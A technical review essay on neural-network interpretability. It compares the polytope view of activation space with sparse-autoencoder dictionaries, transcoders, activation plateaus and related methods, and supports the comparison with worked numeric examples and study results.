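These tests suit SpaDE because, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, each point belonged to one cluster, each word to one part of speech and each photograph to one class. The original argument for dictionaries was about concepts that occur together, such as a duck and sunlight. Distance is a less natural measure for these, because adding sunlight to the duck's activation moves it away from the duck's prototype. If λ is very large, only the nearest prototype is active, which is the same as clustering. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialized, and they don't claim that it is the best encoder in general.

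### Latents and polytopes are two levels of one structure

A latent's receptive field is the union of all the SAE polytopes whose active sets include that latent. In the earlier three-latent JumpReLU example, latent 3's half-space consists of four polytopes, with the active sets {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Latent 1's half-space consists of only three, because {1, 2} never occurs. Conversely, a polytope is the overlap of its active latents' receptive fields, minus the receptive fields of all the other latents. An SAE's latents and polytopes therefore describe the same division of space, but the polytopes describe it in finer detail.

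The choice between polytopes and latents is therefore less stark than it seemed. Using latents as the unit ignores most of the conditions that define a polytope, so the same part can appear in many polytopes. For latent i, that part is the rank-one matrix d_i w_iᵀ, which contributes to the map of every polytope in the latent's receptive field.

Budd and colleagues show that this reuse makes an SAE less accurate. They worked out the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each of a set of regions. It places the regions much as a clustering algorithm would and gives each region its own average and principal directions, so the first entry of the code means unrelated things in different regions. An SAE has to build the maps for all its polytopes from one shared dictionary, so it can't fit each region as closely. On 100 points drawn from three clusters in a plane, TopK SAEs had lower errors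 than plain clustering, but higher errors than clustering with a separate principal direction for each cluster.

There are also useful levels between a single latent and a polytope. Zhang and colleagues define a "unit" as the region where several chosen latents are all active, whether or not the other latents are. Defining a unit takes far fewer conditions than defining a polytope, which requires every latent's state, and a unit can still be much more selective than a single latent.

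They prove exactly when such combinations help in a ReLU SAE. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. One latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the concept's convex hull doesn't touch that of the other points. Several latents together can do it as long as the concept's hull contains none of the other points (or points arbitrarily close to them). In Hindupur and colleagues' test, one latent can't separate an inner cluster because the other clusters surround it. Several latents can if the clusters don't overlap, because nothing else then lies inside the inner cluster. Latents that look polysemantic individually can therefore identify a single concept together.

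Trained SAEs behaved this way in a test like Hindupur and colleagues'. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, and a combination of seven scored 0.887. With TopK, three latents raised the score from 0.441 to 0.958. The gains on real data were less consistent. Five ReLU latents raised the score for photographs of tench (a kind of fish) from 0.446 to 0.768, but three latents raised the score for one-star restaurant and business reviews only from 0.541 to 0.590. Each extra condition removes some wrong examples but can also remove right ones.

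Across both architectures, the best score for 12 of the 15 image and text concepts came from a single TopK latent. This doesn't make the single latent a simpler unit, because the other latents set some of its boundaries.

The regions of a real language model's SAEs also don't line up well with human categories. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching their letter. The latent for "b", for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

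### Do an SAE's boundaries match the network's?

Little in an ordinary SAE's training pushes it to reproduce the network's polytopes. The loss depends only on the activations at one layer, while the network's polytopes in that space depend on the weights of the layers that follow. Replacing all the later layers would move the network's boundaries, but training on the same activations would still produce the same SAE.

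When an SAE represents a curved concept, it can create boundaries that are unrelated to the network's thresholds. Some concepts seem to lie along curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes one way to represent a manifold, using many latents that each cover a small part of it. An accompanying post from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes a looser version in real networks, where the parts overlap and differ in size. In its temperature example, one latent is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat. As the temperature changes gradually, the activation crosses from one set of latents to another. These crossings occur because the SAE covers a curve with straight directions, and the network itself may treat the whole range smoothly.

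Li's study of Pythia models gives the most direct evidence that some SAE boundaries have no counterpart in the network. Li took SAEs from neighboring layers, set one latent in the earlier layer to zero, and recorded the effect on the next layer's latents. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed the next layer's active set in 74–89% of cases. Reducing a latent by just 10% changed it in 19–25%. When zeroing a latent changed the active set, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in latent values.

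At the median, decoding only the latents that had switched gave a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the network's activation. The reconstruction error has to cancel the excess, because an activation equals its reconstruction plus the error. If the activation moves smoothly and the reconstruction jumps, the error must jump the opposite way. In the three-latent example, the output at (0.5, 0) is (0, 0) and the error is (0.5, 0). Just past that point, the output is about (0.5, 0) and the error is zero, though the activation has hardly moved.

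The effect was much smaller in the one pair of ReLU SAEs. At least one latent switched in 69% of cases, but the switches accounted for only 5% of the change, as expected for latents whose values start at zero when they switch on.

Li also tested whether the switches in the active set help predict the model's behavior, using its preference for the correct verb form after a subject. One prediction kept the original active set, and the other updated it. Updating predicted the active latents much better but the model's preference worse, with an average error of 0.285 instead of 0.146. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. The test covered only one task and left out the change in reconstruction error that cancels the jumps, but it suggests that crossing a TopK boundary often reflects the SAE more than the model.

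It also makes single latents a less stable unit. A latent's margin is the distance between its score and the point where it would switch on or off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) explains that rewording a text without changing its meaning can shift the score by more than this margin and switch the latent off.

None of this measures where the network's own boundaries are. A ReLU network's output doesn't jump at its polytope boundaries either, and the Pythia models use a smooth activation function, so they have no exact polytopes to compare with the SAE's. Nobody appears to have measured directly how often an SAE's boundaries match those of the network it is used to interpret.

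The closest thing to such a measurement was made on transcoders, which predict a layer's output, so their maps can be compared with the layer's own. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how an output responds to small changes in the input. For a piecewise affine function, the Jacobian is the matrix for the current polytope. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that they matched up to scale. Latents that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05.

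Even the latents that resemble neurons don't have exactly the same boundaries as the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a match if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. At 0.7, two directions can be up to about 46 degrees apart. The matching latents were also active only about a third as often as their neurons, so they covered a smaller part of the space. However, Gemma's neurons don't switch sharply between off and on, so the researchers had to choose a cutoff for counting them as active.

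An SAE's regions could be right even if they match the network's polytopes poorly. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found were much larger than polytopes, so an SAE might follow the few boundaries that matter to the output and miss most of the others. One could test this by moving from one prompt to another and recording where the SAE's active set changes and where the model's output changes, but Janiak and colleagues didn't use SAEs. Their results also varied between models, and Gemma didn't fit the pattern.

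## Does a dictionary of directions leave the network's nonlinearities unexplained?

A dictionary describes a layer's input, but the layer's output also depends on its neurons' thresholds. A neuron activates when its total input exceeds its threshold, and in superposition even unrelated features contribute to that total. Black and colleagues concluded that explanations probably have to account for the thresholds, noting that large networks perform much better than purely linear ones.

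Suppose a neuron detects feature A, whose direction is (1, 0, 0). The neuron's input weights are also (1, 0, 0), and its bias is −0.5. Features B and C have directions (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95), so each adds 0.3 to the neuron's input when present at strength 1. Feature D points partly away from A and subtracts 0.2. Feature A is absent throughout this example.

| Active features | Input, including bias | Output |
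|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B and C, each at strength 0.8 | 0.48 − 0.5 = −0.02 | 0 |
| B, C and D | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |

Features B and C turn the neuron on only together, although neither is the feature it detects. Weakening them slightly or adding D turns it off. A dictionary entry for B can't specify B's effect on this neuron, because that effect depends on which other features are present and how strongly. The polytope does determine whether the neuron is on, because its activation pattern includes the neuron's state.

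However, the dictionary and the network's weights together contain nearly all the information needed. Write the activation as x = c + Σ z_i d_i + e, where z_i is the value of latent i, d_i is its direction and e is the reconstruction error. The neuron's input is then

w·x + b = Σ z_i (w·d_i) + (w·c + b) + w·e.

Each overlap w·d_i is fixed, so researchers need to compute it only once. With the overlaps and the latents' values, they can work out which neurons turn on, unless the dictionary's reconstruction error pushes one across its threshold. They still have no fixed rule for what each feature does by itself. A layer of 3,072 neurons and a dictionary of a million latents also have about 3 billion overlaps.

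### Leaving the nonlinear step to the circuit

A commenter in the forum discussion of the polytope paper objected that using directions doesn't mean assuming the network is linear. Researchers look for meaningful directions between the nonlinear steps. They then separately explain how each step turns the old directions into new ones, and this explanation is the circuit.

The commenter's example was a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can represent a number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network represents the sine and cosine of each angle along directions in activation space, and needs to compute

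cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

No linear map can multiply cos a by cos b, so the network's nonlinear parts must compute the product. We can explain this step by giving the directions before it, the directions after it and the formula that connects them, without listing any polytopes.

This answer is good where someone has found such a formula, but most layers of a language model do many things at once, and nobody has a comparable formula for them. Finding meaningful directions in such a layer's input and output doesn't explain how the layer turns one into the other. Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes were worth the effort, and accepted that polytopes would add little if networks mainly use linear representations.

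### Does normalization favor directions?

The forum objection about LayerNorm was that its rescaling depends on every feature present, which should favor directions over polytopes. Consider a simpler kind of normalization, which divides a vector by its length, and a neuron that switches on when the first entry of the normalized vector is above 0.5. The vector (1, 0) switches it on. Adding an unrelated feature along the second axis gives (1, 2), which normalization shrinks to about (0.45, 0.89), and the neuron switches off. The two features are at right angles, so the change comes from the rescaling rather than from overlap between them. Because unrelated features can disrupt a code that depends on exact lengths in this way, training should favor a code that doesn't depend on them.

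Black and colleagues found this plausible, but added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes are cones, and an activation's length doesn't affect which cone it is in. But each cone still contains many directions, and adding a feature can move an activation from one cone to another. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) has a boundary through the origin. It is on at (2, 1), but adding 2 along the second axis gives (2, 3), where it is off. Normalization therefore weakens the argument from length but doesn't address the argument from interference.

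### How much interference matters in practice?

Interference could exist everywhere and still be too weak to matter on real inputs. The most detailed measurements so far concern the connections between features. When features share a small space, their connections share it too, which creates nonzero weights between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In one of their toy models, interference weights overlapped in size with useful weights, so removing the small weights wouldn't get rid of the interference. They suggest that explaining a whole model, rather than its behavior on one prompt at a time, may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights.

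A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs gave about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, but other connections nearly always outweighed its effect. The researchers ranked all the weights by their effect on the output and removed the weakest 70%, which raised the model's loss by 0.01 and its perplexity by 1%. Removing the weakest 85% raised the loss by 0.1 and perplexity by about 11%.

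The study supports the view that interference is usually negligible, but only for a tiny model, and some of the weights that affected the output made predictions worse. The model has one layer, so small errors can't build up across layers, and the researchers didn't count how often interference switches a neuron on or off. Removing 70% of the weights still leaves about 99 million, many more than the original model's parameters.

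### Plateaus around real activations

A deep network needs some way to stop small errors from building up. Theories of computation in superposition predict that it will do this by filtering out small, scattered changes while still responding to real features.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's activation near the start of GPT2-small in a random direction and measured the change in the model's predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started instead from a random vector with the same average and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that the explanation might be trivial, since GPT-2 could behave oddly on vectors it never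 produces.

Plateaus are another view of the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found. Janiak and colleagues also drew flat slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B and colored each point by how closely the model's output resembled its outputs for three texts. During training, smooth blends of color became solid patches.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, looked for the cause of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They moved gradually between the activations of two texts that differed only in the last token. When they held each MLP layer's output at its average along the path, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost identical plateaus, so normalization isn't necessary for them. Each layer flattened the plateaus a bit more and sharpened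 the edge between them.

They then measured the density of polytope boundaries at each step along the path, counting a neuron as on if its output was positive. The density rose moderately where the model's output jumped, but not elsewhere on the path or on a path without plateaus.

This fills a gap left by Janiak and colleagues, who compared neurons only at the two ends of each path. Stable regions still appear far larger than single polytopes, but polytope boundaries are more crowded at the edges of stable regions, much as the polytope lens predicted for boundaries between meanings. Neither result is conclusive. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence about size indirect, because they didn't measure or count the regions, and the evidence about density comes from example texts in one model.

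In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues reported similar regions in newer models, namely Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation around a circle centered on the origin and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. Real activations lay in basins, where the output changed slowly. A circle through two real activations usually crossed a barrier between them, where the output changed faster. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

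### Do plateaus respect the dictionary?

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) replaced each active latent in a real activation with another that was active about as often, keeping the original latent's value. The resulting activations had much weaker plateaus than real ones. This suggests that an activation is more than a collection of latents, since otherwise the network should respond to the synthetic activations as it does to real ones.

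A second recipe also preserved how similar each latent's direction was to the strongest latent's. This made the plateaus stronger, but still weaker than real ones. The second recipe did better in another test, which moved a real activation step by step toward a target. The model's output jumped after an average of 41 steps when the target was another real activation, 50 when it came from the first recipe and 43 when it came from the second. Reconstruction error explained little of the difference in plateaus. The network evidently responds to relationships between latents that a list of latents leaves out.

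Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, give a reason to keep directions anyway. They found directions for concepts such as gender by averaging the differences between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations toward one of these directions, or a mixture of two, until the model's later activations changed by a set amount.

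Let a and b be the amounts of the two directions, scaled so that either one reaches this threshold by itself at 1. The mixtures that just reach it roughly satisfy

a^p + b^p = 1.

If p is 2, the mixtures that have the same effect lie on a circle, and only the overall size of the change matters. If p is larger, a mixture has to be larger than either pure direction to have the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for SAE latents and 2.02 for random directions. The result for concept directions held in five other models.

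This preference is consistent but weak. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction, compared with 41% if each direction had a completely independent threshold. The true preference may be stronger, because the measured directions probably only approximate the network's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

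We would expect a preference for pure directions if the network suppresses interference, which is usually spread over many directions. Such suppression would help explain why researchers can often ignore interference, but it would also mean that the nonlinearities make this possible. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also offer another possible explanation of plateaus. Real activations may lie near a curved surface, and the network may pull small deviations back toward it without treating any fixed set of directions as special.

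Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven major families of open-source models, some layers partly undo the previous layer's output. They suggest that a layer may add several candidate features and the next may remove the unsuitable ones. A dictionary trained between two such layers could therefore include features that the next layer is about to remove.

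### Strength and shape

Two experiments provide evidence against the simplest version of the directions view, in which a stronger feature means more of the same thing. In the 2022 experiment, scaling up a cougar's activation made it a cheetah. In the other, Finlayson and colleagues rotated Llama activations from English text toward the direction for Chinese. The model kept predicting English tokens at first, then switched to Chinese as the activation entered a second basin. The direction therefore had little effect on the choice of language over one range of strengths and a large effect over another.

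They used this to choose how strongly to steer each activation, aiming for the slowest point of the next basin. On text from a different source than the tuning text, this lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens to 6.6%, from 8.2% with the best fixed strength. The share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%, and the remaining tokens belonged to neither group. The basins matter, but steering along a single direction with one well-chosen strength already achieved most of the effect.

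Other features need more than one direction. The clock in the modular-addition example is two-dimensional, because an angle needs both a sine and a cosine. A dictionary could cover the circle with a latent for each hour, but a list of twelve latents doesn't show that 12 is next to 1. Sharkey and colleagues raise the general problem that dictionary learning treats features as an unordered collection and doesn't explain why they are arranged as they are.

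Shafran and colleagues cite growing evidence of such multidimensional features, and their Gaussian regions are one way to handle them. Each region has a center and ten directions of its own, so the method describes an activation by a location and an offset within the region. A region for movies, for instance, has directions that separate genres. Steering activations toward a region's center worked better than steering with SAE latents in most of their tests, often by a factor of two. The regions' separate sets of directions resemble the polytope lens's idea that directions are valid only locally. But the method learns from activations alone, so like an SAE, it doesn't explain what the next layer does with them.

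### Smooth activation functions and attention

Most of these experiments used models that have no exact polytopes. GPT-2 uses GELU, so Black and colleagues' activation patterns for GPT2-small were approximate, as were those of Shinkle and Heimersheim. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest repeating the work on OPT, a family of language models that use ReLU.

Balestriero and Baraniuk's soft version of the theory, which replaces the on-off pattern with probabilities, covers such functions. A ReLU neuron with input a chooses between two formulas, 0 and a. If the soft version gives the second a probability of σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the neuron outputs the average

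σ(a) × a + (1 − σ(a)) × 0 = a σ(a),

which is exactly SiLU, the function in Llama 3. GELU has the same form with a slightly different probability.

At a = 4, the probability is 0.98 and the output is 3.93, close to ReLU's 4. At a = 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the output is 0.31, so the neuron is partly on. The probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 whenever a is between about −2.2 and 2.2. The ordinary on-off pattern is a good summary if most neurons' inputs are outside this range, but if many are inside it, the pattern leaves out real differences in how far each neuron is on.

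The soft version keeps a code for each input and indicates how far to trust it, but it loses the property that made polytopes attractive, a single affine map throughout a region. The map now changes with every small movement of the input, because the probabilities do. The map at a point also doesn't give the response to a small change there. At a = 0.5, the neuron multiplies its input by 0.62, but its output rises at a rate of 0.74, because increasing a also increases the probability.

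Llama 3 and Qwen models use SwiGLU, which departs further from polytopes. Each SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights, g and r, and outputs SiLU(g·x) × (r·x). The first factor, the gate, changes sign across a flat boundary, and Janiak and colleagues counted these sign changes in Qwen2. But when g·x is large and positive, the output is close to (g·x)(r·x), which isn't affine. If g·x = 5 and r·x = 3, the output is about 15. Doubling x raises it to about 60 instead of 30.

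Attention has no on-off thresholds. It scores each token, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average information from the tokens. With two tokens whose scores differ by 4, the weights are about 98% and 2%, so a larger difference barely changes them. Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that attention could therefore also produce plateaus, although it contributed little to those in GPT-2 Large.

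If the highest-scoring token received all the attention weight, attention would also divide the activation space into regions with sharp boundaries, one region for each token that can score highest. If we ignore normalization and change only the current token's activation x, each earlier token's score is a linear function of x, so the boundary between two earlier tokens' regions is flat. These boundaries depend on the earlier tokens, so they move when the context changes. The current token can also attend to itself, and that score is quadratic in x because the query and the key are both computed from x. The region where it scores highest generally has curved boundaries, so it need not be a polytope.

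## Which methods describe directions and nonlinearity together?

An SAE describes the vector that enters an MLP layer but doesn't explain what the layer's thresholds do to it. Several methods try to describe both, and they differ in whether they keep the network's own nonlinearity, replace it with a simpler one, or require a network without thresholds.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two equations as an SAE but a different target. For an MLP's input x it computes

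z = ReLU(Wx + b), y' = Dz + c,

and training brings y' close to the MLP's output instead of back to x. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, minimized ‖MLP(x) − y'‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term is the L1 penalty of the early SAEs. Latent i reads along its encoder row w_i and writes its decoder column d_i. As in an SAE, the latents define polytopes with one affine map each, and these take the place of the MLP's own.

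The main benefit is that the connections between latents no longer depend on the input. When latent i in one layer feeds latent j in a later layer directly, it adds

z_i (d_i · w_j)

to j's score. The first factor changes with the input, but the second never does. With SAEs before and after an MLP, the path instead runs through thousands of neurons, whose states depend on everything else in the input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, but not learn whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, the fixed factor shows this for every pair of latents.

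Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections, rather than text that activates the latents, to work out what some latents in GPT2-small respond to. One latent received input from earlier latents for semicolons, years, surnames and opening parentheses. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations, and confirmed this by checking the text that activated it. In a blind rating of latents from Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. In three models, transcoders also disturbed predictions no more than equally sparse SAEs did, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

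*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's output, using a model whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest latents was 52.6% higher. The test favors transcoders because the model has exactly the structure they assume.

### The right output by a different route

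A transcoder can predict a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a layer that computes the absolute value of each input entry with two neurons, ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i). A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point p, with ones in the first three entries and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder also learned a latent that was active on p and produced all of p by itself. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active on p instead of three.

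For an input with only three entries, such a latent could compute p × ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2). At p, it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). At (1, 1, 0.5), the layer gives (1, 1, 0.5), but the latent gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) if no other latent is active. The latent has a boundary at x1 + x2 + x3 = 2 where the layer has none. Its map near p is also wrong, because it makes every output depend equally on all three inputs, while the layer passes each entry through separately.

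As a remedy, Olah proposes penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. A ReLU layer's Jacobian is the sum of the active neurons' rank-one terms, so it reflects how the layer computes its output as well as what the output is. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing latent. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobians exactly in real models, because some of the layer's Jacobian is probably a side effect of superposition.

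Real transcoders are far from a perfect match, as the earlier comparison of Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B showed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also describes pairs of transcoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points. When each transcoder had a million latents, only about 22,000 latents appeared in both, and about half of those resembled neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each one's positive and negative activations count separately.

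Shabalin and Piotrowski then tried keeping only the most active neurons for each token. With a trained linear correction, these neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, though they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. But some transcoder latents represent things that no single neuron does. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching latent contained the phrase, while this was true of the best-matching neuron for almost none of them.

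### Transcoders that write to many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU(W_l x_l), y'_l = D_1→l a_1 + D_2→l a_2 + … + D_l→l a_l.

Here a_l lists the latents that read from layer l, and D_1→l holds the directions that the first layer's latents write to layer l. Because a latent can write to several layers, a feature that those layers use may need only one latent, which makes circuits simpler. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. They tested only prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of them.

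To study a particular prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The output then matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but the replacement may still use different mechanisms to produce it. They therefore change latents in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the circuit they found. They generally did, with some deviations.

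*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how such a circuit can leave out steps of the computation. In a toy model that computes yes/no logic, these transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. For example, suppose one layer gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" and a later layer gets from "Texas" to "Austin". A single latent for "Dallas" could write both results, and the sparsity penalty favors this because one latent is active instead of two. The predictions would be right, but the explanation would omit the second step. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku did find latents for Texas on this question, so this doesn't always happen.

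### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder latent reads one number from its input and writes one direction. This suits operations on specific inputs better than operations that work the same way on many inputs. For example, researchers at Anthropic found that transcoders described addition as a lookup table, with one latent for sums like 6 + 9. On the 12-hour clock from earlier, a lookup table needs 144 latents, one for each pair of numbers. But adding 5 rotates the angle by 150° whatever the starting hour, so twelve rotations, one for each number added, cover every case.

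Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed building the replacement from such operations. Their mixture computes

y' = the sum over t of φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x.

Each term has a gate and a transform. The gate, φ(e_t · x − b_t), is a number that depends on the input's component along one direction, e_t. If φ is a ReLU or JumpReLU, the gate is zero on one side of a flat boundary. The transform is the matrix U_t V_t. V_t reduces x to a shorter list of numbers, whose length limits the matrix's rank, and U_t expands the list to the size of the output. A sparsity penalty on the gates, weighted by the size of each matrix, keeps most transforms off for any one input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations, and gives a rotation for modular addition as an example.

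The gates divide the activation space into polytopes, and the active transforms determine the map in each one. Ten transforms can supply the maps for up to 1,024 regions, so this is the closest existing method to a set of regional maps with reusable parts. But the maps aren't affine, because the gate also scales the transform. Suppose the gate is ReLU(x1 − 1) and the transform rotates its input by 90°. At (2, 1), the gate is 1 and the output is (−1, 2). At (3, 1), the gate is 2 and the output is 2 × (−1, 3) = (−2, 6), so the effective matrix has doubled within one region.

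A transform also has no output direction of its own. It maps some directions to others, so researchers need SAEs before and after the layer to identify those directions.

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku by combining transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of 128, eight of 64 and sixteen of 32. With the same number of active units, even their smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

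That comparison counts each active transform as one unit, although a transform can contain up to 512 rank-one pieces and a transcoder latent contains only one. Ten active transforms could therefore contain thousands of pieces. The mixtures have fewer units to label, but each unit is harder to understand.

In the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians also matched the MLP's substantially better than the transcoders'. Larger transcoders matched less well than smaller ones, while the mixtures' match changed less with size. The difference is partly because a transcoder with 50 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 50.

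The main weakness is that it's hard to tell what a transform does. Its gate is usually easy to label. For example, one gate opened on Spanish text and another on periods. But the team could make little sense of the pairs of SAE latents that each transform connected most strongly. Tracing individual prompts worked better, although some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent. The team calls these results preliminary.

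*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) independently introduced a similar method, Mixture of Decoders. Its transforms can have full rank, and they share most of their parameters because full-rank transforms would normally need too many. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable functions, but nobody has yet compared the two methods thoroughly.

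### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, left the original MLP in place and trained two SAEs together, one on its input x and one on its output y. They wanted each output latent to depend on only a few input latents, so they minimized

‖x − x'‖² + ‖y − y'‖² + (λ/k²) × the sum of |J_ij|.

J_ij is the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes. Both SAEs use TopK with k active latents. If the MLP used ReLU, then for active latents this rate would be

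J_ij = e_i · (VSW d_j),

where d_j is the input latent's decoder direction, e_i is the output latent's encoder direction, and VSW is the matrix that the MLP applies in the current polytope. The dictionaries supply the directions and the network supplies the regions. Training looks for directions that make the regional maps sparse.

The two-neuron network from earlier, y = h1 + h2, shows how a connection can depend on the polytope. Suppose an input latent has the direction (0, 1) and an output latent equals y. At (2, 1), both neurons are on and the polytope's matrix is (2, 0), so J for this pair is 0. At (2, 3), only the first neuron is on and the matrix is (1, 1), so J is 1.

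With 32,000 latents in each SAE, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only the active latents matter, so with k = 32 there are 1,024 entries to compute. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little time.

On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the method made the Jacobian much sparser. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, and interpretability scores stayed similar. The Jacobian was also much sparser for trained models than for randomly initialized ones, which is useful evidence because automated labels had not distinguished the two.

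A derivative describes only small changes, and a larger change might push neurons across their thresholds. To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input latent's value, which is typically about 2.5, and measured the effect on an output latent. The derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs of latents. Some of this agreement may be easy to get, because the method pushes most derivatives toward zero. The test also changed only one latent at a time, whereas interference comes from several features acting together.

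Jacobian SAEs show which input latents affect which output latents, but not how the neurons produce the effect. The published version covers one MLP at a time and doesn't handle the gated MLPs in most newer language models. It also inherits the problems of SAEs. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a forum post that combines sparse connections with cross-layer transcoders, reports cases where feature splitting kept the dictionary from finding the direction that mattered to the computation.

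The penalty has some theoretical support. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding sparse dependencies can help recover the hidden variables behind a dataset. However, they assume that the data determine the hidden variables uniquely, which is generally false when a dictionary has more latents than dimensions.

### Groups of neurons

The method in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, discussed earlier, builds its units from the MLP's own neurons. If each column of a matrix A holds the neurons' activations on one token, the method approximates A as

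A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a direction representing a group of neurons, and Y gives how much each group contributes to each token's activations. To keep the groups small, the method sets all but the largest entries of each column of Z to zero. It doesn't define regions, because it measures the activations after the network has applied its thresholds.

Related groups share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the groups for the seven days of the week had a set of neurons in common, and amplifying these raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in Monday's group raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six. The model thus seems to represent "Monday" by combining a part that means "day of the week" with a part that identifies the specific day. The other days mostly followed the same pattern.

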